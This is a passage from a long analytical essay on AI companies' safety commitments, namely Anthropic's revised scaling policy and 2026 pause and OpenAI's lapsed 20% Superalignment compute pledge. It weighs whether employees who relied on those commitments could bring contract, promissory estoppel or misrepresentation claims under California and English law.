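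For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the policy, crossing it means that the rate of progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public report understated it. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

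A company under the old policy would have had a strong reason to avoid that conversation, so this is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that people assess risk more honestly when the answer does not force a pause. However, Anthropic could redact METR's review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, but readers still cannot check everything behind the figures.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical of the change than GovAI, but agreed that a company that is not going to keep a commitment should revise it openly instead of breaking it silently. I think this is right, because openness helps employees decide whether to stay. Staff at Anthropic could see on 24 February that the pledge had gone, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment researchers had to work out for themselves that the promised computing power was not coming. But open revision does not make up for a job that an employee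 turned down two years earlier.

### The threshold arrives

On 10 November 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined that it met the threshold for AI-driven research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have reached the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

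Under the old policy, this would have been about when Anthropic had to have much stronger security or stop. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had redefined the threshold in February and revised it again in April and July, and the old exception for careless competitors might have applied. But the people who said in February that the company was dropping the rule shortly before it would have mattered had a point. Karnofsky had said much the same in arguing for urgency.

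Anthropic still slowed down when Amodei announced a halt on 30 November, which pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had triggered it. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

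OpenAI had done something similar in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said a security breach had forced the company to pause its training.

Both sides can cite these pauses. They support Karnofsky's claim that dropping the promise did not mean refusing to stop, and they count against Mowshowitz (2026), who in October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the listing documents to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. They also weaken the argument that pausing alone would ruin a company. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, although one day's trading is weak evidence and six weeks is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky had feared.

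The new restraint remains modest and at the company's discretion. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". He hopes to formalise some of the company's voluntary steps over time, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Roadmap now includes a policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027.

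## Contract and promissory estoppel claims

Anthropic now decides for itself whether to pause, but an employee who took her job because of a published commitment may think the company owed her something. She could argue that the commitment became part of her employment contract. She could also use promissory estoppel, a rule that lets a court enforce a clear promise, even without a contract, if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. No court appears to have ruled on either argument in a case about a lapsed safety commitment. The closest cases are about job security, demotion and withdrawn job offers.

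### When a policy becomes part of the contract

In California, at-will employment is only a default. In Foley v. Interactive Data (1988), an executive said his employer had repeatedly assured him that his job was secure. The California Supreme Court held that such assurances can create an implied contract, which is formed through conduct without being written down. To decide whether one exists, judges look at the employer's policies, what it told the employee, how long she has worked there and what is usual in the industry.

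The same court narrowed this in Guz v. Bechtel (2000). John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel for over 20 years, with raises and good reviews, when it closed his unit. The California Supreme Court said an employee needs evidence of an "actual mutual understanding" on particular terms, and that long and successful service does not prove one by itself. But it said a company's written personnel policies can bind it, and that a disclaimer in a handbook is evidence but does not settle the question. Otherwise an employer could go back on promises it had made for its own benefit and wanted employees to rely on. People who see safety commitments as recruitment promises make much the same argument.

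Guz still lost his main argument because nothing in Bechtel's policies stopped it from reorganising, so it could close his unit for any reason. By the same logic, OpenAI probably broke no contract just by disbanding its Superalignment team, since it had pledged computing power but never promised to keep the team.

Both of those cases were about dismissal, but policies on other matters can also become contract terms. In Scott v. Pacific Gas & Electric (1995), the California Supreme Court upheld a finding that the company had agreed not to demote staff without good cause. The test was whether the employer had promised a significant benefit and the employee reasonably understood the promise as binding.

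Most safety commitments do badly on this test. A pledge to pause is meant to protect the public, and a researcher benefits from it only as everyone else does. She could reply that the pledge affected what she would be working on. That explains why she cared, but a judge may well think it describes her values more than her terms of employment. A pledge of computing power is closer to an ordinary working condition, like a university promising a chemist a laboratory.

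### How an employer can end a policy

Even if a safety policy did become a contract term, the company could probably withdraw it. The leading case is *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, and that it would keep this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. It warned them in January 1990 that the policy might not last, and announced in October 1991 that the policy would end the following April. In court, the company chose not to argue that any change had materially affected its business plan.

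The California Supreme Court ruled for the company, four to three. The court held that an employer can end a policy of indefinite length if it does so after a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits, such as pensions that staff have already earned. Employees who keep working accept the new terms. The majority thought the "so long as" condition did not give the policy a definite length, because nobody could reasonably measure whether it had been met.

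Chief Justice Ronald George dissented in the California case, which Pacific Bell won by one vote. He pointed out that the company had told staff the condition was not an "easy out". He also said employers make such promises to keep good workers when they are scarce, and that under the majority's rule a promise was "only as good as the employer's desire to keep the promise". Habryka made a nearly identical objection to the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in the argument over Anthropic's pause.

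The test mostly favours Anthropic when applied to the RSP. The pause pledge lasted about 29 months, against six years at Pacific Bell, but the court set no minimum, and 29 months is a long time in AI. No employee had a vested benefit in the pledge. Anthropic's weakest point is notice. Pacific Bell warned its managers and later gave them nearly six months' notice, while Anthropic seems to have published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, though staff may have heard about it sooner. A court might find that Anthropic should have given more notice, but it is hard to see what the extra months would have been worth to a researcher whose pay did not change.

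*Asmus* is more useful to employees when a company has lapsed without saying so. The majority said that Pacific Bell had to follow its policy while it was in force. A company that quietly stops following a policy has not ended it, so it can't rely on its right to do so. That right also covers only policies of indefinite length, and OpenAI pledged its 20% of computing power "over the next four years". If that pledge was a contract term at all, OpenAI had no general right to drop it before July 2027.

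### What promissory estoppel requires

Under promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise whether or not both sides meant to make a contract. California courts take the rule from section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. A promise binds the person who made it if they should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, if someone did, and if enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy "as justice requires".

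To win a promissory estoppel claim, an employee has to prove a clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance, and a substantial loss as a result. The claim has a better chance in California than in New York, where courts have generally refused to apply promissory estoppel to employment.

*Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004) is the most useful case on how much such a claim is worth. Joseph Toscano ran a piano store for a company called Fields. Greene Music offered him a management job starting on 1 September 2001, so he resigned from Fields on 1 August. Greene withdrew the offer in mid-August, and he eventually found work that paid less. The trial judge awarded him $536,833, with $119,061 for pay he had already lost and $417,772 for pay he would lose before retiring in 2017.

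Greene argued that it owed only one month's pay, because Fields could have dismissed Toscano at any time. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that an at-will job depends on the will of the employer and the employee, and that an outsider who persuades the employee to leave can't take advantage of that. Toscano could therefore claim the pay he would have earned at Fields if he could prove it with reasonable certainty.

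But he had not proved it. His expert witness admitted that "all I have done is arithmetic", and nobody had called his old boss to testify about how long Fields would have kept him. The court cancelled the damages for the period after the first month and ordered a new trial on the amount.

### The 20% pledge, element by element

Suppose a machine-learning researcher in Seattle reads OpenAI's Superalignment announcement in July 2023. She resigns from a software company, moves to San Francisco and joins the team on 1 October. OpenAI disbands the team in May 2024, and she leaves on 31 May instead of accepting a transfer.

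The pledge is a much clearer promise than OpenAI's mission statement. Yolles (2025), discussing Elon Musk's lawsuit in a law review blog, thought the mission statement was too open to interpretation to count as a clear promise, since OpenAI could argue that giving millions of people a free chatbot fulfilled it. The pledge specifies a percentage, a period and a fixed base, which is the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

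But the promise does not have a schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year. If most of it was due in the last year, the company owed the team very little by the time it disbanded it.

The announcement also dedicated the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore argue that work elsewhere in the company counts. It could add that its computing power has grown so much since 2023 that a fifth of the old total is no longer much, and that it has until July 2027 to use it. She would have a decent answer to part of this. OpenAI said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT,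 so those projects should not count towards the 20%.

**Failure to perform.** The shortfall was large, according to Kahn's anonymous sources. The team's computing power came out of the company's ordinary budget, and the managers who reassessed that budget every quarter routinely turned down the team's requests for more. An employee who sued could demand the budget records. One source said the shortage existed from the beginning, while others said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. If it began before she accepted the job, she might also have a misrepresentation claim, which covers promises that a company never intended to keep.

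Her strongest point is that OpenAI should have expected her to rely on its announcement. It told successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch", and invited them to apply. OpenAI would find it difficult to say it did not expect people to change jobs because of the announcement.

OpenAI warned readers that the project might fail and that its research priorities would change, but it gave no such warning about the computing power. That makes her reliance more reasonable than that of someone who joined Anthropic because of a policy the company had said it would update.

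**Reliance in fact.** She also has to prove that the 20% was a real reason for her move. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Superalignment* job advert doesn't help much, because it mentioned "vast amounts of compute" but not the percentage. An email from August 2023 telling a friend that she was leaving because of the 20% would be stronger evidence than any testimony she could give now.

In *Elon Musk, et al., v. OpenAI, Inc., et al* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's false advertising claim because he had not relied on OpenAI's public statements, in the same order that refused the former employees' brief. Musk had agreed to fund the company before it published the statements, and had helped to write them. The researcher did not help write the announcement, but members of OpenAI's earlier alignment team who moved to the new one, and perhaps knew how the figure came about, might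 face a similar objection.

The judge let Musk argue that OpenAI's conduct had created an implied contract, although she found that his emails with its founders did not form an express one. She also repeated her earlier view that it was a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made him any binding promises. So informal assurances can be enough to get a case to trial, though Musk later lost his.

**Injustice.** The court then has to decide whether leaving the employee without a remedy would be unjust. In a California judgment published by FindLaw, the court said an employer cannot expect someone to quit a job and move across the country, only to be dismissed "before the ink dries on his new lease". She moved too, but she got the job, the title and the salary. Toscano got none of these from Greene Music, so his case for a remedy is much easier to make than hers.

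### What she could recover

Assume her old job paid $40,000 a month, with $25,000 in salary and $15,000 in shares she could sell. OpenAI pays her $30,000 a month plus OpenAI equity. That is $360,000 a year before equity, within the advert's range of $245,000 to $450,000. Moving costs her $25,000. After resigning, she is out of work for four months, and on 1 October 2024 she starts a job that pays as much as her old job did.

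Under *Toscano*, a court would compare what she received over those twelve months with what she would have earned by staying in Seattle. But the judgment also quotes a limit from the Restatement that, unless the company has been unjustly enriched, damages should not leave her better off than if it had kept its promise. That limit matters a great deal here because she would still have taken the lower salary and paid to move if OpenAI had delivered the computing power.

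| Over 12 months | OpenAI equity counted as worthless | OpenAI equity worth $30,000 a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay from the old job if she had stayed there | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| What she received, minus moving costs | $215,000 | $455,000 |
| Loss from leaving the old job | $265,000 | $25,000 |
| Pay from OpenAI, minus moving costs, if it had kept the promise and she had stayed | $335,000 | $695,000 |
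| Loss from the broken promise | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Most she could recover (the smaller loss) | $120,000 | $25,000 |

Both results are optimistic because they depend on her proving that the Seattle company would have kept her for the whole year, which Toscano failed to prove about Fields. She should ask her old manager to testify. They also depend on leaving OpenAI having been a reasonable response to the lapse, when the company was offering the team's members other work. If the court thinks she should have stayed, the broken promise cost her no money, because she would have earned the same salary whether or not the company kept it. A colleague who accepted the transfer also lost no salary, and so has practically no claim.

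The equity weakens her claim. If it was worth about $33,000 a month instead of $30,000, she lost nothing by leaving Seattle. Given how much OpenAI's valuation has risen since 2023, she will most likely recover nothing. She could argue that the shortage of computing power damaged her career because she would otherwise have published better research. That may be true, but it is much harder to prove than Toscano's lost pay, most of which he couldn't prove.

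Courts have discretion in these cases, and a judge who thought OpenAI had behaved badly might award her more. Still, a trial would probably cost more than she could win.

### Why no court is likely to order the computing power

The researcher may care more about getting the computing power than about damages. But under California's Civil Code, a court cannot order the company to deliver it if the agreement's terms are too uncertain to show exactly what the company must do, and the missing schedule alone might make them too uncertain. A judge would also have to decide which projects count as work on superintelligence and whether an hour on a 2023 chip equals an hour on a newer one. Someone would then have to check the company's compliance every quarter.

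Judges dislike that kind of work. At a February 2025 hearing on Musk's request to halt OpenAI's restructuring, Judge Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyers that their proposed order would "effectively have me running the business", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*. If Musk, a co-founder who had given the organisation tens of millions of dollars, could not get such an order, an engineer who worked there for eight months is very unlikely to get one.

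### A promise made to staff

Anthropic's pledge on non-disparagement agreements, which is still in the current RSP, is a better basis for a claim than a pledge to pause. It concerns Anthropic's own staff, so it fits the test in Scott much better.

The remedy is simpler too. If Anthropic refused to let a departing employee keep her shares unless she agreed never to criticise its safety work, her loss would be the value of the shares. A court could also refuse to enforce the clause, and nobody would have to supervise the company afterwards. Departing OpenAI employees faced a similar demand, but they had no published promise like Anthropic's to cite against it.

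The pledge covers safety concerns, so it might not protect someone who criticised the company's treatment of its staff. Under *Asmus*, Anthropic could withdraw the pledge for the future with reasonable notice, but it would have more trouble applying a withdrawal to someone who had already spoken out in reliance on it.

### What the offer letter can change

A company's lawyers will start with the offer letter. *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide, Inc* (2006), a summary by the law firm Proskauer, describes a manager who countersigned a letter stating that his job was at will. The California Supreme Court ruled against him without a trial. The letter defined "at will" as the right to end the job at any time, and the court rejected his argument that this left open whether the company needed a reason.

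Many offer letters also contain an integration clause, stating that the letter is the complete agreement. *Guz* allows outside evidence to explain, add to or contradict a written agreement only if the agreement was not meant to be complete, so a researcher with this clause in her letter will struggle to add the 20% pledge as a contract term. She can still argue promissory estoppel, which does not need a contract, though OpenAI would say she could not reasonably rely on an announcement after signing a document that superseded it.

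It may help her if the letter came late. Proskauer's *Blitz v. Fluor Enterprises, Inc* (2004) describes a man who had worked for Raytheon in New Jersey for 12 years. Fluor told him that its job in California was long-term, gave him an at-will agreement only after he had resigned, and told him it would not enforce the at-will term. The court let his fraud claim go ahead. It therefore helps a researcher to record when each document arrived and when she gave notice.

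The more reliable solution is to put the commitment in the letter. For the Seattle researcher, a clause might read:

> Until 5 July 2027 the Company will allocate at least [number] accelerator-hours per quarter to the Superalignment team. If it allocates less in two consecutive quarters, or disbands the team, the Employee may resign within 90 days and receive twelve months' salary. The same payment is due if the Company dismisses the Employee without cause after such a shortfall. This clause overrides any other term of this letter and any published policy, and only a document signed by both parties can change it.

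With this clause, she would not have to prove reliance or what her old employer would have done. The company would owe her $360,000, three times the best result in the table. It could still spend its computing power elsewhere, which makes the clause easier to agree to than a right to the chips themselves. Executives often negotiate similar terms that let them resign with severance pay if their jobs change significantly.

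The same idea works for a risk policy. Someone joining Anthropic in 2024 could have asked for a contract term granting severance if the company later dropped the pledge to pause in the policy then in force. Few recruits have the bargaining power to get such a term, but those AI companies compete hardest for may well have it, and they would at least learn from a refusal how committed the company is to the policy.

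### Arbitration, releases and time limits

Many American employers require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator. If the researcher's contract has an arbitration clause, she would get no jury, probably no published decision, and very limited rights of appeal. A few successful claims by employees would therefore not necessarily set a precedent for others.

Where an arbitration clause appears can affect whether it is enforceable. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide to California employment law, cites a 2012 case in which a court refused to enforce an arbitration clause in a staff handbook because the handbook said it was not intended to create a contract. A company that says its policies are not contracts may therefore be unable to enforce the parts it wants to rely on.

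A release is more dangerous because a departing employee who signs one gives up her legal claims, usually in return for severance. In *Asmus*, 60 former managers sued, and 52 of them lost because they had signed releases, before the question of whether Pacific Bell could end its policy was reached in their cases. California law protects people from releasing claims they do not know about, but standard forms ask them to waive that protection, and most sign.

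Kahn reports that after OpenAI's exit terms became public in May 2024, Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he would fix the paperwork for former employees who asked. That offer may not have restored any legal claims they had released.

California generally allows four years to sue on a written promise and two on an oral or implied one. If OpenAI broke the pledge in May 2024, she could have until May 2028 to sue on the written announcement, but a claim based only on what a manager told her in an interview expired in May 2026.

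### Staff in London

A researcher at Google DeepMind, or in the London offices of OpenAI or Anthropic, can't sue on promissory estoppel as Toscano did. In English law, promissory estoppel can stop someone from enforcing their legal rights after promising not to, but it does not give anyone a right to sue. The Court of Appeal settled this in Combe v Combe (1951), when a woman tried to enforce her former husband's promise to pay her £100 a year. She had given nothing in return, so she had no contract, and estoppel could not replace one. If a company promised a departing researcher that she could criticise its safety work and then sued her for doing so, estoppel might give her a defence, but it would not get her damages if the company had failed to provide a promised 20% of its compute.

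An employee could argue that the safety policy was part of her contract, but English courts ask whether a document was meant to set terms between employer and employee, and most risk policies read like statements to the public.

English law instead implies a duty of trust and confidence into every employment contract. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, set out the duty in Malik v BCCI (1997). BCCI was a bank that collapsed in 1991 after widespread fraud. Two former employees who had known nothing about the fraud said that having worked there made it impossible to find jobs in banking. The Lords held that an employer must not, without reasonable and proper cause, act in a way likely to destroy or seriously damage its employees' trust, and that employees can claim the financial loss that results.

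A company that openly revises its policy and explains why, as Anthropic did, would probably have reasonable and proper cause. Secretly failing to keep a pledge that it was still using to recruit would be harder to defend, though still much less serious than running a corrupt bank, as BCCI did. The researcher would also have to prove her loss. When test cases against BCCI came to trial in 1999, the employees failed to show that the scandal had kept them out of work.

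The duty may be more useful to her as a reason to resign. If the breach is serious enough, she can leave and treat herself as dismissed. She is then entitled to pay for her notice period and, if she has worked there long enough, can claim unfair dismissal. She has to decide fairly quickly, because an employee who keeps working for months after discovering the breach may lose the right to resign over it.

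## Misrepresentation claims

A misrepresentation claim depends on whether the company's statement was false when the company made it, not on whether the company later broke its word, as in a contract claim. An employer's right to end a policy on notice, which protected Pacific Bell, is therefore no defence to a lie. If OpenAI never intended to give its Superalignment team the computing power, it hardly matters that the 20% pledge had no schedule. But if OpenAI meant the pledge in July 2023 and lost interest by November, the researcher who moved from Seattle has no fraud claim, however badly the company treated her team afterwards.

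### Lying to get someone to take a job

The leading California case concerns Andrew Lazar, president of his family's restaurant equipment company in New York, where he had worked since 1972. In 1989 Rykoff-Sexton began recruiting him for a job in Los Angeles. He said he was worried about leaving a secure job and uprooting two teenage children. According to Lazar, Rykoff assured him that the new job was secure, that the company was financially strong and that his pay would soon rise from $130,000 to $150,000. When he asked for a written contract, Rykoff refused and told him "our word is our bond."

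Lazar moved in 1990 and lost the job two years later. He alleged that when Rykoff recruited him, it had just had its worst results in recent history, was planning a merger that would eliminate his position, and had a policy limiting raises to 2% or 3% a year.

In *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)* (1996), Justice Kathryn Werdegar wrote for the California Supreme Court that Lazar could sue his employer for fraud. An employee has to prove that the company made a false statement, knew it was false, and intended the employee to rely on it, and that the employee justifiably relied on it and was harmed as a result. A promise that the company never meant to keep counts as a false statement, even if it is not enforceable as a contract.

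Rykoff argued that employees who lose their jobs should generally be limited to contract claims. The court answered that an employer can dismiss its own staff without lying, but has no power to make someone leave another company. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could disband a team whenever it liked, but it had to persuade an engineer in Seattle to leave her job.

The court also said that such an employee's damages can include the cost of moving, the lost income and security of the old job and, in a suitable case, punitive damages. This is more generous than the capped damages under promissory estoppel.

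The closest case to a safety researcher's is *Stewart v. Jackson & Nash* (1992), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Victoria Stewart was an environmental lawyer at another firm when a Jackson & Nash partner approached her. She said he told her that his firm had recently won a large environmental client and was setting up an environmental department, which she would run. She joined, but spent most of the next two years on general litigation. Eventually a partner allegedly told her that the firm had never really had such work.

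The judges separated the firm's statements about the present from those about the future. She could sue over the claims that it had won a client and was setting up a department, because they were about the present. The promise that she would run the department was about the future, but it was a false statement of present fact if the firm already knew it would not appoint her. She could not sue over the firm's stated expectation that she would serve the client, except to the extent that it implied the client existed.

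OpenAI's statement "We are dedicating 20%" closely resembles the firm's "we are setting up a department". If nobody at OpenAI had arranged to set any computing power aside, the statement was arguably false on the day OpenAI published it, even if people there hoped to do so later. The court also accepted that Stewart's injury was the damage to her career from two years outside her specialty, which began well before the firm dismissed her. A researcher who spent eight months short of computing power could describe her loss in the same way.

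Both courts ruled before either employee had to prove the facts. Jackson & Nash said it had spent a year trying to win environmental work, and if a jury had believed that, Stewart could have lost her claim about the promise that she would head the department.

An at-will clause is a weaker defence against a misrepresentation claim than against a contract claim. Justia's *Lacagnina v. Comprehend Systems, Inc* (2018) summarises a case in which a California jury awarded an employee $556,446, including $226,446 for fraud by the company's founders. The trial judge removed the fraud award and the damages for emotional distress. The Court of Appeal partly reversed that decision, holding that at-will employment does not protect an employer from liability for fraud if it deliberately promises pay it never intends to provide.

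### Section 970 and the move to California

California also forbids anyone to use knowingly false statements to persuade a person to move into, out of or within the state for work. The rule, section 970 of the California Labor Code (1937), covers statements about subjects including the "kind, character, or existence" of the work, how long it will last and what it pays, whether spoken, written or printed in an advertisement. Section 972 (1937) lets the worker recover double her damages without waiting for a prosecution. A violation is also a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in jail.

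The legislature wanted section 970 to protect migrant workers, but courts have applied it to sales staff and managers. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2710. Solicitation of Employee by Misrepresentation* (2025), the standard jury instruction, requires proof that the employee changed her residence. A temporary move is enough, and the California Supreme Court once applied the law to a two-week move. Someone who left Google for OpenAI and kept her flat in San Francisco has no claim under section 970, even if OpenAI misled her.

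The most useful recent decision is the California Court of Appeal's *White v. Smule, Inc* (2022). Kenneth White moved from Washington State to the Bay Area to be lead project manager at Smule, a maker of music apps. He said the company told him he would build and lead a team of project managers. Smule eliminated the position five months later, within two weeks of White submitting a multi-year plan to improve Smule's operations. His offer letter said the job was at will and that no promise outside the letter was valid.

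The court held that the letter prevented White from relying on assurances that the job was long-term, but not on what Smule had told him about the kind of work. It also found enough evidence of intent for a trial. Smule had said it needed a project manager and then dropped the role within months, and a senior manager had given conflicting accounts of why he dismissed White. A jury could infer that Smule had only wanted White's advice on how to improve its operations.

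The Seattle researcher could make the same argument, that experimental work on a team with a fifth of OpenAI's secured computing power is a different kind of work from the same job without it. OpenAI would answer that computing power is a resource, and that she did do alignment research, as advertised. Her argument seems stronger than OpenAI's for someone whose experiments needed a lot of computing power, but much weaker for a theorist. Anthropic's pledge to pause would be harder to fit into section 970, because it concerns what the company will do with its models much more than any one employee's daily work.

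If her OpenAI equity is worthless, she could recover up to $530,000 under the law, double the $265,000 she lost by leaving Seattle. Under promissory estoppel she could recover at most $120,000. OpenAI would argue that her four months out of work resulted from her decision to resign. If that argument succeeded, her loss would fall to $105,000 and the doubled figure to $210,000. If the equity is worth as much as her salary, the doubled figure is at most $50,000 and could easily be zero.

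### Puffery, opinion and honest changes of mind

These claims depend on proving that the company knew its statement was false, and courts require more evidence of this than the lapse itself. In Tenzer v. Superscope (1985), the California Supreme Court said that a plaintiff whose only evidence of fraud is that the other side did not perform will never reach a jury. The company's three main defences are that the statement was too vague, that it was an opinion, or that the company meant it and later changed its mind.

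The puffery defence is strongest for mission statements. Nobody can test whether OpenAI's primary duty was to humanity, so it is hard to prove the claim false. The defence is weaker for OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, since stopping is a definite act. It is hardly available for the 20% pledge. Some sentences contain both puffery and factual claims. If a recruiter says "we take safety extremely seriously, and no model ships until the safety team signs off", the first half is puffery, but the second is a factual claim that a sign-off procedure exists.

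A company's judgment about risk is an opinion, as when Anthropic called the consequences of its late safety tests minimal. An opinion is normally a misrepresentation only if the speaker did not hold it. California's jury instructions make an exception for a speaker who claims special knowledge that the listener lacks. An AI company talking to a candidate about unreleased models would often fit that description.

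The hardest defence to overcome is an honest change of mind, and the facts about several commitments support it. Google kept its ban on weapons work for almost seven years. Anthropic kept its pause pledge for 29 months, argued about it in public and explained why it was giving it up. Karnofsky, who helped to shape such policies, seems to have thought in 2023 that even the central rule was open to revision. That slightly weakens Anthropic's defence, but thinking that a rule might change is very different from having no intention of following it.

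To overcome these defences, an employee needs documents from before she accepted the job.

| Commitment | False when made if | Documents that could show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: 20% of secured computing power | Executives had no plan to provide it | Computing budgets for mid-2023 and messages about the announcement |
| OpenAI: stop competing with a safer project | Leaders had already decided they never would | Founders' emails and what OpenAI told investors |
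| Anthropic: pause if precautions fall behind | Leaders already planned to drop the rule instead of pausing | Drafts of the 2023 policy and board papers |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Google was already planning such work | Bids and internal reviews of military projects |
| Anthropic: no agreements that silence safety concerns | Its exit agreements already did so | The standard agreement in use that month |

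The last row is the easiest to prove, since a single document would settle it. In the other rows, the company holds the evidence, and the employee normally gets access only if her claim survives a motion to dismiss. But fraud claims have to be specific from the start. Werdegar noted that an employee suing a company must give the names of the people who made the false statements, their authority to speak for the company, whom they addressed, what they said and when.

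OpenAI's announcement appeared under the names of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who presumably expected to get the computing power. The researcher would therefore have to show that the executives who controlled the budget knew it would not be provided and let them announce it anyway. That is possible but complicated to prove.

People who joined shortly before a commitment lapsed have an advantage. Suppose another researcher accepted a job on the team in March 2024, after managers had spent months turning down the team's requests for computing power, as Kahn's sources described. By then OpenAI knew that it was falling short of the pledge, but the announcement inviting her to apply was still online. American law generally requires someone who learns that their earlier statement has become untrue to correct it if they know that another person is about to act on it. She would have to prove what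 OpenAI knew when it hired her, not what anyone intended in July 2023. Likewise, a Google engineer who joined in December 2024 would have a much better claim than one who joined in 2019 if Google was already preparing to remove its weapons pledge and told her that it still applied.

An employer's carelessness is rarely enough to support a misrepresentation claim. California allows claims for negligent misrepresentation, but only over statements of existing fact, so a company cannot be liable there for a negligent promise. New York limits such claims to defendants who owe the plaintiff a fiduciary duty, which is why Stewart lost that part of her case. English law is more favourable to employees. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, once an employee shows that a false statement of fact led her into the contract, the employer has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement.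 This would help a researcher at Google DeepMind in London if a manager told her that a safety procedure existed when it did not, but it would do little for her if the company broke a promise that the manager had meant to keep.

### Musk v. Altman

No employee's misrepresentation claim against an AI company over its safety commitments seems to have reached trial. The closest case is Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which he claimed that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman persuaded him to fund the company by promising that it would remain a nonprofit.

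In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Musk's fraud claim continue, in the same order that rejected the former employees' brief. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk had adequately alleged a promise to keep the nonprofit structure and a hidden plan to use his money to create a profitable business. She called the statements "actionable non-puffery". The ruling is encouraging for employees, but Musk was relying on private communications with the founders about money he was about to give. A hiring manager's email to a candidate is closer to that than a charter on a website is.

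In the order, the judge dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped with the fraud, because its involvement began in July 2019, after the promises Musk described. She wrote that later conduct could not make Microsoft liable for an earlier fraudulent promise.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported that at a hearing on 7 January 2026 the judge said a jury must decide whether Altman promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit company. She did not rule formally that day, but the case went to trial.

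By the time the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April, however, fraud was no longer among the claims. The remaining claims were breach of charitable trust (misuse of money given for a charitable purpose), unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach. The jury still saw the kind of evidence that a fraud case would need. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes a journal that Brockman kept in OpenAI's early days. Musk's lawyer questioned him about an entry which said that starting a for-profit and cutting Musk out would be "morally bankrupt". Few employees could expect to find such a document, and even this entry can be read as Brockman talking himself out of the plan.

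On 18 May the nine jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, so they did not reach the other questions. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims from the bench. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) quotes her saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

The two sides had given different dates for when the three-year limit on the trust claim began to run. Musk said he did not realise what had happened until late 2022, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became known, and that the removal of the profit caps in 2023 completed the breach. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024.

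Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (The Decoder, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

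The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had made a binding promise, whether Altman meant it, or whether the restructuring broke it. The trial was also not about safety commitments. Law360 reports that the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. The verdict does not bind OpenAI's employees, since they were not parties to the case, but OpenAI will probably use the same defence against them.

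### How long employees have

In California, an employee has three years to sue for fraud from when she discovered the facts, or should have. That period can start before she has proof, as soon as she has good reason to suspect that someone has wronged her. This rule is hard on employees because they see more than outsiders. Musk could argue that he was no longer at OpenAI when it changed, but a researcher whose requests for computing power are repeatedly refused will struggle to say that she suspected nothing.

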